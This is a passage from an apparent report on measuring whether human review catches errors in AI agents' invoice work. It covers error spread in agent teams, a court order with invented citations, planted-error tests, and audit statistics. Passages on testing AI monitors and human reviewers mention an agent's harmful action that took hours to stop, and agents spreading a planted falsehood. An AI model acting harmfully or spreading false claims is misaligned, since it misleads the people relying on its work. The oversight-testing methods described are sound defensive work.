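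With *g* at 2 and no retraction, reviewers have to find more than half of all errors to prevent runaway growth. But errors that no reviewer can see would still double every week, even if reviewers found 70% of errors overall.

The value of *g* varies widely too. An approved invoice for one desk may never influence another decision, whereas a note about a busy supplier's delivery charges could affect dozens. In the model, copies of an error are also as easy to catch as the original. In practice, a cited approval could make them harder to catch, or repetition could make them easier.

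Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, found a similar threshold for agents that read one another's messages. In their model, a false claim spreads at first if

*β* × *ρ* > *δ*

Here *β* is the chance that an agent adopts the claim from one message, *ρ* measures how strongly the agents are connected, and *δ* is the chance that an agent drops the claim in a given round. When Xie and colleagues fitted the model to teams of agents with one planted falsehood, *δ* was between zero and 2.5%, so the agents hardly ever corrected the falsehood by themselves. By the end, 82 to 100% of them relied on it. The tests can't show how often such a claim would arise without someone planting it.

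### Agent teams with and without a central check

Much of the work that reaches a reviewer has already passed through several agents. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams on six kinds of task: web research, financial analysis, planning in Minecraft, office work, software repair and command-line work. The study tested 260 combinations of task, model and team structure, giving teams and single agents the same overall computing budget.

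In the "independent" teams, agents worked separately and the software joined their outputs without comparing them. In the "centralised" teams, a lead agent checked the others' work before combining it.

| | One agent | Independent team | Centralised team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 46.6% | 37.0% | 46.3% |
| Average turns per task | 7.2 | 11.4 | 27.7 |
| Error amplification in the agents' working record | 1.0 | 17.2 | 4.4 |

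The figures of 17.2 and 4.4 are estimates of how much extra work came from failures between agents, based on the text that agents produced while working. They don't mean that independent teams gave 17 times as many wrong answers. Independent teams failed 63% of tasks and single agents 53%, a ratio of about 1.2. Centralised teams failed about as often as single agents.

Teams whose agents checked one another's work, centrally or among themselves, made 22.7% fewer factual errors than single agents, while teams whose agents worked independently made 4.6% more. Central checking was especially good at preventing agents from losing track of facts they had already established. The rate was 8.3% in centralised teams and 24.1% in independent ones.

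Checking used part of the computing budget. Centralised teams did 81% better than single agents on financial analysis, where agents could divide the work, but 50% worse on Minecraft planning, where each step depended on the one before. Kim and colleagues' measure of error amplification did not predict success once they accounted for other features of the teams.

The numbers may not apply to newer models, because the strongest models in the study, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are now well behind the best. Adding agents tended to stop helping once a single agent could complete about 45% of the tasks, so a stronger model may gain little from a team. The way unchecked errors spread is more likely to hold, because any mistake goes straight into the result if nobody compares the outputs. The experiments also had no human reviewers.

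Errors don't always multiply as work passes between agents. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) had chains of agents refine one another's answers in ten fields. In chains of three, a score for unsupported or false claims fell from 0.422 after the first agent to 0.272 after the last. Factual accuracy also fell, from 0.789 to 0.769, so the later agents probably removed or softened some true statements along with the false ones. Each agent saw the original question as well as the earlier answers, so it could check those answers against the question.

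### Two invented cases in a court order

In a divorce case in the US state of Georgia, a judge's order cited two nonexistent cases taken from a lawyer's filing (*Shahid v. Esaam*, Court of Appeals of Georgia, 2025).

Nimat Shahid and Sufyan Esaam separated in July 2021, and Shahid moved to Texas. Esaam filed for divorce in April 2022 and notified her through "service by publication", a public notice for people the other side can't find. The court granted the divorce that July. In October 2023 Shahid asked the court to reopen the case, arguing that Esaam had not tried hard enough to find her.

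Esaam's lawyer filed a response citing seven cases that appear not to exist. After a hearing, the trial court rejected Shahid's request. Its order, which the same lawyer had apparently drafted, relied on two of those cases.

In *Nimat Shahid v. Sufyan Esaam*, the Court of Appeals of Georgia allowed Shahid to appeal in an order dated 18 July 2024. She pointed out in her brief that the two cases were fictitious. Esaam's brief didn't address this and cited 15 cases, of which seven were fictitious and four were real but irrelevant. It used one of the fictitious cases to support a request for legal fees.

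On 30 June 2025 the appeal court threw out the order, told the trial court to hold a new hearing, and fined the lawyer $2,500, the most the law allowed. The judges suspected that AI had produced the false citations, but they made no finding about "who (or what)" had put the two cases in the order.

| Point in the case | What a check required | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The lawyer's response (input) | Looking up the seven cases | The lawyer filed all seven |
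| The draft order (reuse) | Looking up any case before copying it | Two fictitious cases went into the draft |
| The trial court's decision (review) | Looking up the cases the order relied on | The court issued the order |
| The reply to the appeal (retraction) | Withdrawing the two cases | The brief ignored the challenge and added 11 bad citations |
| The appeal (second review) | Searching for the cases independently | The court confirmed that they didn't exist |

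Once the trial court issued the order, the error became harder to remove. If an appeal court has no transcript of a hearing, it normally presumes that the trial court followed the law. Shahid hadn't supplied a transcript, and Esaam argued in a brief that the appeal court therefore could not review the trial court's findings. Shahid overcame the presumption because anyone could confirm that the two cases didn't exist. If the order had misdescribed real cases, overcoming the presumption might have been much harder.

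The person who exposed the error was the one it had harmed. The purchasing office can only partly rely on this, because a supplier will complain about being underpaid but may say nothing about being overpaid. Errors in a supplier's favour are therefore more likely to stay in the record and become precedents.

### Where to cut the chain

The office can intervene when people enter information, when reviewers check proposals, when agents store results, and when someone retracts an error. In the model, these steps affect *b*, *s*, *g* and *r*. The table shows how each change affects the long-run error rate, again with 4% fresh errors and two new errors from each reused one.

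| Change | If reviewers find 70% of errors | If reviewers find 40% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | Keeps growing |
| Halve the fresh errors | 5% | Keeps growing, from a lower start |
| Halve the share that escapes review | 5.7% | 10% |
| Halve the new errors from each reused error | 5.7% | 10% |
| Retract half the escaped errors before reuse | 5.7% | 10% |

If errors are already multiplying, better input only slows the growth. The office also has to catch more errors, reuse fewer or retract more.

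Courts have mostly focused on input. LaGrone (2026), in *Florida Supreme Court adopts new AI courtroom rules amid rampant misuse*, reports that people filing court documents in Florida will have to certify that whatever they cite exists and is accurate, or face sanctions. A county court in Georgia now requires filers to disclose AI use, according to WSB-TV's *Metro Atlanta judges now requiring AI disclaimers* (2026). Florida's rule addresses invented cases more directly because it requires someone to vouch for each citation, while disclosure only shows a judge which filings deserve a closer look. Both rules depend on the filer's honesty, so a court should still look up the cases it relies on before it issues an order.

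At the review point, the most useful change is still to give the reviewer a source that the agent didn't use.

The purchasing office could most easily start with what its agent stores. An approved invoice is evidence of what the hospital paid, but not of what it owed. The manager could therefore write, "Use the contract, never an earlier approval, to justify a price or charge." The agent could still learn the layout of a supplier's invoices from old examples, but it would no longer accept a delivery charge because an earlier one had been missed.

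Checking lessons before storing them can also help. When Wang and colleagues had a stronger model assess each rule before an agent stored it, the agent's success rate on shopping tasks rose from 38.7% to 46.0%. But the success rate of agents that normally discarded their rules fell from 56% to 44% when the researchers gave them approved rules to keep. An office should therefore have a specific reason for storing a lesson, even if the lesson has passed a check.

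Retraction works best soon after the error, before other work depends on the mistake. If a reviewer finds the $60 charge on the day of the first payment, the office has to recover one payment and withdraw one example. After 20 invoices, it has to recover $1,200 and check every rule the agent has derived from them.

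## Measuring whether the two points work

The missing rule on medical equipment raised the number of wrong proposals that got past review from 12 to 42 a week, but the purchasing office's routine figures stayed the same. To notice such a problem, the office has to test its reviewers on cases where it already knows the answer, or look for errors where they did not.

### Figures that can mislead

An approval rate of about 97%, or 972 of 1,000 proposals, fits very different situations, even if all 28 rejections are right.

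| | Wrong proposals | Caught | Approved by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good agent, careful reviewers | 30 | 28 | 2 |
| The office as described so far | 40 | 28 | 12 |
| Poor agent, careless reviewers | 140 | 28 | 112 |

If the approval rate rises to 99%, the agent may have improved or the reviewers may have stopped looking.

An activity log can show that someone didn't read an item, but not that they did. A reviewer who approves a 12-page contract four seconds after opening it clearly hasn't read it, but one who approves it after four minutes may have read it or may have been on the phone. Speed and confidence are also poor measures, since Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that both could rise while accuracy hardly changed.

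Company-wide figures usually leave out the cost of checking. In Singapore, 70.7% of firms that had adopted AI reported higher productivity. But the CIVIC-AI white paper by Wu and colleagues points out that the country's statistics don't capture the full cost of verification, rework and recovery.

### Planting errors

The most direct test of review is to plant errors and count how many the reviewers catch. Each week for four weeks, someone outside the review team could put an error into ten correct proposals and mix them with the rest. The payment system must block these ten even if the reviewers approve them. Reviewers should know that the office plants errors, but not where, and should find out soon afterwards which ones they missed.

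If they catch 28 of the 40 planted errors, their estimated detection rate is 70%. The 95% interval, the range of true rates that fit this result reasonably well, runs from about 55% to 82%. With 40 planted errors, the office would probably notice a fall to 40% but not to 60%. It would need about 320 to estimate the rate to within five percentage points.

The office can use the detection rate to estimate how many real errors escape. If reviewers catch 28 real errors a week and that is 70% of the total, there are 40 errors and 12 escape. Using the interval's limits instead of 70% gives a range of 6 to 23 escaped errors.

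These estimates also depend on which errors the office plants. Suppose 28 of the 40 planted errors contradict the price entry, and the other 12 match a wrong price entry but contradict the contract. Reviewers might catch 24 of the first kind (86%) and 4 of the second (33%). If only one real error in ten were of the second kind, the true detection rate would be about 80%. The office should therefore report detection rates for the two kinds separately.

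The office also needs to count false alarms, where a reviewer rejects correct work, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every planted error. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* distinguishes four outcomes of a screening decision: hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections.

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) proposes planting errors at AI developers, whose own agents now do much of their research, and measuring the share that gets past both the automatic monitors and the human reviewers behind them. Outside researchers have tested some of the monitors this way, but Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of the human reviewers. They note that US clinical laboratories must already process samples whose results the regulator knows but the laboratory does not.

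### What airports have learned from test images

Airports have tested security screeners with planted errors for years. Software adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag, then tells the screener whether they spotted it. Real weapons are rare, and people tend to miss rare things, so the images are meant to keep screeners alert as well as to measure how many they catch. Under EU rules, screeners who catch too few must take more training and pass a test before they return to work.

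Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, studied one European airport where screeners caught 88% of the test images. They asked 51 screeners to rate 600 of the images. By these ratings, 34% looked unrealistic, for example because the weapon seemed to pass through a shoe or lay where no attacker would put it. The share was 65% for images of loose items in a tray and 8% for images of bags.

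Unrealistic images are probably easier to spot, so Riz à Porta and colleagues think the 88% overstates how often screeners would catch a real weapon. The results are still useful for comparing screeners, because those who do well on test images also tend to do well in certification tests. Similarly, the purchasing office can trust a change from one quarter to the next more than the 70% itself.

The tests can also fail for administrative reasons. *Aviation Security*, a 2016 report by the US Congress's audit office (GAO), found that nearly 14% of airports had submitted no test-image results for 2013. At some of them, staff had switched the test images off because the software didn't work with new X-ray machines.

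GAO also describes secret tests in which people tried to carry prohibited items past screeners. When an outside contractor repeated these tests at 40 airports, screeners did worse than they had when local staff ran them. Officials concluded that the earlier pass rates had probably been too high, and suspected that the tests had not stayed secret. At seven of the ten airports GAO contacted, officials had trouble finding testers the screeners would not recognise. Secrecy will be even harder to keep in an office of three reviewers, which is another reason to have an outsider choose the planted errors.

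### Making planted errors realistic

Planted errors are often too easy to find. When Litvak planted errors in psychology papers, AI reviewers found nearly all of the first set, so he made a harder set, partly by deleting information. Of the 100 errors in the final set, the best system found 71 and the worst found 30. Litvak still didn't know how closely these errors resembled those in real papers.

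Reviewers can perform far better on planted errors than on real ones. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (Kumar, Bararia and Raj, 2026) tested AI code reviewers on a scale from 0 to 1 that rewards finding bugs and penalises false alarms. The best model scored 0.847 on planted bugs and 0.066 on real ones. The planted bugs were in changes of about five lines, while the real bugs were in changes that typically had over 100.

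The second score is probably too low, because software had marked every passage that a bug fix changed as the location of a bug. On a separate set of real code changes where people had identified the problems, the same model scored 0.364, still less than half its score on planted bugs.

The purchasing office can avoid much of this problem by copying past errors that reached a supplier or the bank. It should include some omissions, such as a missing delivery charge, and keep the errors about as large as real ones, since people catch large errors more easily.

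### Estimating the errors that everyone missed

The office can estimate how many real errors remain by having two people review the same proposals without seeing each other's results. Biologists have estimated fish numbers this way since the 1890s, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next.

Suppose two reviewers check 240 of the riskier invoices. One finds 24 errors and the other finds 20, including 16 that both found. The first reviewer therefore found 16 of the second's 20 errors, or 80%. If the first also found 80% of all the errors, there are 24 / 0.8 = 30. In general,

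total errors ≈ (found by the first × found by the second) / found by both

Between them, the reviewers found 28 different errors, which leaves an estimated two that both missed.

This simple formula tends to give too low a number when there are few errors. Webster and Kemp (2012), in *Estimating Omissions from Searches*, derive a better estimate:

missed errors ≈ (found only by the first + 1) × (found only by the second + 1) / found by both

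Here that is 9 × 5 / 16, or about 2.8, with a standard deviation of 2.5, so five missed errors would not be surprising.

Both formulas assume that every error is equally easy to find and that the reviewers work independently. Suppose eight more invoices were wrong because of a price entry that both reviewers trusted. The reviewers would have missed about ten errors, but the estimate would not change. Webster and Kemp warn that two searchers who share such a weakness will overestimate how thorough they were. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* found that, with fewer than four inspectors, such estimates were substantially too low. The office should treat the estimate as a minimum.

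### Showing that errors are rare

Before the office stops reviewing a group of invoices, such as those for stationery, it needs evidence that few of them are wrong. If a share *p* are wrong, the chance that *n* randomly chosen invoices are all correct is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *n* is about 3/*p*. So if the office thoroughly audits about 3/*p* randomly chosen invoices and finds no errors, it can be 95% confident that the error rate is below *p*.

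In the checking model, review stops being worthwhile below an error rate of 1.2%. To show that an agent's rate is below that, the office would need to audit about 250 invoices without finding an error. Even an agent with an error rate of 0.6% would pass this test only 22% of the time, and one with a rate of 0.1% would pass 78% of the time. An audit that allowed one error would need about 395 invoices.

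If the auditors catch only 70% of errors, 250 audits that find none show only that the error rate is below about 1.7%. The result applies only to the agent and the kind of invoice they tested, so a new model needs a new audit.

Lijo gives an example where review could have stopped. A small AI model wrote 140 financial briefs without an error, which puts its error rate below 2.1% if the briefs count as independent. That assumption is generous, because the briefs covered only 20 sets of company filings. At the costs Lijo assumed, checking was worthwhile only if the error rate was above 4.5%, and about 67 briefs without an error would have been enough to rule that out. A larger model checked every figure in 20 of the briefs and corrected nothing. Having the larger model write the briefs alone would have cost less than half as much.

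### Measuring the input

For each confirmed error, someone can record whether the agent had the information it needed. If ten of 40 confirmed errors came from a missing entry and six from an outdated one, the input point accounts for 16 errors, or 40%. The sample should include errors found through supplier complaints and thorough audits, because relying only on reviewers' own corrections would make missing entries look rarer than they are.

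Listing the entries that agents used this month, with the date a person last compared each with its source, is more informative than averaging the age of every entry in the record, because an old price that nobody uses does no harm. If agents used 150 entries and nobody had checked 30 of them for a year, buyers could check those 30 first. An old entry may still be right, so the more important number is how many of the 30 are wrong.

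Repeated questions from agents often point to an entry missing from the record. If agents ask 14 times whether the glove price covers the outpatient clinic, one new entry should answer them all. If they keep asking after the buyer has replied, either the reply never went into the record or the agents can't find it there. The record may be incomplete even when agents ask few questions, since they often guess instead. The office should therefore also count the assumptions agents mention in their proposals.

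### Measuring the repair

Pistillo and colleagues divide the response to an agent's harmful action into three delays: until a monitor flags it, until a person looks at it, and until someone fixes it. In an incident OpenAI disclosed, the monitor took up to 15 minutes to flag the action and a person started reviewing it three minutes later, but stopping the agent took another 2.5 hours. Shortening that last delay could have saved the most time.

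The office can record when a wrong entry took effect, when someone discovered the mistake, when agents stopped using the entry, and when someone dealt with its last dependent. The wrong glove price took effect on 2 March, and the buyer discovered it on 30 June, 120 days later. If the office measured only the time from discovery to retraction, it could report two hours and leave out the 120 days before discovery.

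The office also needs to know what share of the dependents it found, which is difficult because its list omits the ones it missed. It can run a drill in a test copy of the record. Someone adds a false price with 20 dependents, including three budgets that give only a total, and then asks a colleague to withdraw the price. If the colleague finds 17 dependents, the share is 85%. The office should also check which ones the colleague missed, because the three budgets may matter more than the other 17 items together.

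### Time saved and the cost of an error

An agent can save time by leaving errors for someone else to fix. Lijo therefore reports two numbers together:

time saved = 1 − (average time with the agent / average time without it)

excess escaped errors = share of finished work with an error when using the agent − the same share without it

An auditor should check work from both methods without knowing which method produced it. The times should come from records, because people judge their own speed badly. In one study that Lijo cites, developers misjudged the effect of AI on their speed by about 40 percentage points.

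If the agent saves time and lets through no more errors than before, it is worth using. If it saves time but lets through more errors, the decision depends on how much time people lose to each error that gets through. The break-even point is the minutes saved per task divided by the extra errors per task. An agent that saves 18 minutes a task and lets through three more errors per 100 tasks breaks even at 18 / 0.03, or 600 minutes per error. It is worth using only if people lose less time than that to each error.

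Lijo applies this to an experiment in which consultants used GPT-4, a very old model, on a task chosen because the model handled it badly. The model and a short introduction to using it cut the time taken from 37.7 minutes to 26.2, but also cut the share of consultants who reached the right answer from 84.5% to 60.0%. The break-even point was about 47 minutes, so the model was worth using only if someone could catch and undo a wrong answer in less time.

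Suppose an invoice in the purchasing office takes 15 minutes by hand. With the agent, people spend 3.6 minutes checking each proposal, 0.3 minutes on repairs and 1.1 minutes maintaining the shared record. That totals 5 minutes, a saving of 10 minutes per invoice. If 12 errors per 1,000 invoices escape with the agent and five escape by hand, the agent adds 0.007 escaped errors per invoice. It therefore saves time overall if each escaped error adds less than 10 / 0.007, or about 1,430 minutes. An escaped error adds 260 minutes, so the agent is clearly worth using.

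The error rate by hand is the least reliable of these figures. Reviewers who practise on 15 invoices a week would do only 60 in four weeks, too few to measure a rate of five per 1,000. That uncertainty makes no difference here, because even if people never made an error by hand, the break-even point would be 833 minutes. Undetected errors could change the result more. If the missing equipment rule let 42 errors through, and people working by hand would have followed the rule, the net saving would fall from 8.2 minutes an invoice to 0.4.

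### What a workflow record should contain

To judge whether a workflow is worth keeping, Wu and colleagues would have organisations record how it operates as well as what it produces.

| Contents of the record | In the purchasing office |
|---|---|
| The earlier process and the purpose of the change | Staff processed invoices by hand in 15 minutes each; the aim is to save time without paying more wrong invoices |
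| The agent's tasks and authority | It proposes payments but can't change bank details |
| Where people review, override or take over | A reviewer approves each payment, and the manager handles escalations |
| What happens with unusual cases and failures | Staff process urgent invoices by hand if the agent stops working |
| Significant errors and unapproved actions | The wrong glove price, and any message the agent sent without permission |
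| Total human effort, including checking and repair | 5 minutes per invoice |
| Effects on skills, learning, careers and job satisfaction | Whether new buyers can still process an invoice alone |

Most offices could fill in the first six rows within a month, but the last requires repeated observation over years. Wu and colleagues recommend combining these records with employee surveys, partly because staff may use AI unofficially.

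### A one-page audit

After four weeks of testing, the manager's audit of the purchasing office could fit on one page.

| Check | Result | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| 40 planted errors | 28 caught (70%, interval 55% to 82%), but only 4 of the 12 that matched a wrong entry | Show the contract beside each invoice |
| 160 objections by reviewers | 112 right, 48 mistaken | None, since the contract settles most of them quickly |
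| Two separate reviews of 240 riskier invoices | 28 errors found, and probably at least three missed | Check a sample against price lists requested from suppliers |
| Thorough audits of 120 stationery invoices | No errors, so the rate is probably below 2.5% | Keep reviewing these invoices until 250 audits find no errors |
| Causes of 40 confirmed errors | 10 missing entries, 6 outdated ones | Add or replace the entries |
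| 150 entries in use | 30 unchecked for a year, of which 3 were wrong | Correct the three and check every entry in use yearly |
| Repeated questions from agents | 14 about gloves for the clinic | Have the buyer read the contract and add an entry |
| Retraction drill | 17 of 20 dependents found; three budgets missed | Require every budget to link to the prices it uses |
| Time and errors | 10 minutes saved per invoice, 0.7 more errors per 100 | Keep the agent, because an error costs less than 1,430 minutes |

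The audit would take about 74 hours of staff time, including 30 for the stationery invoices and 16 for the second review of the riskier ones. That is more than the office spends on review in a week, so it might do the full audit twice a year. Planting ten errors a week between audits would take a little over two hours a week and could reveal a large fall in detection within a month.
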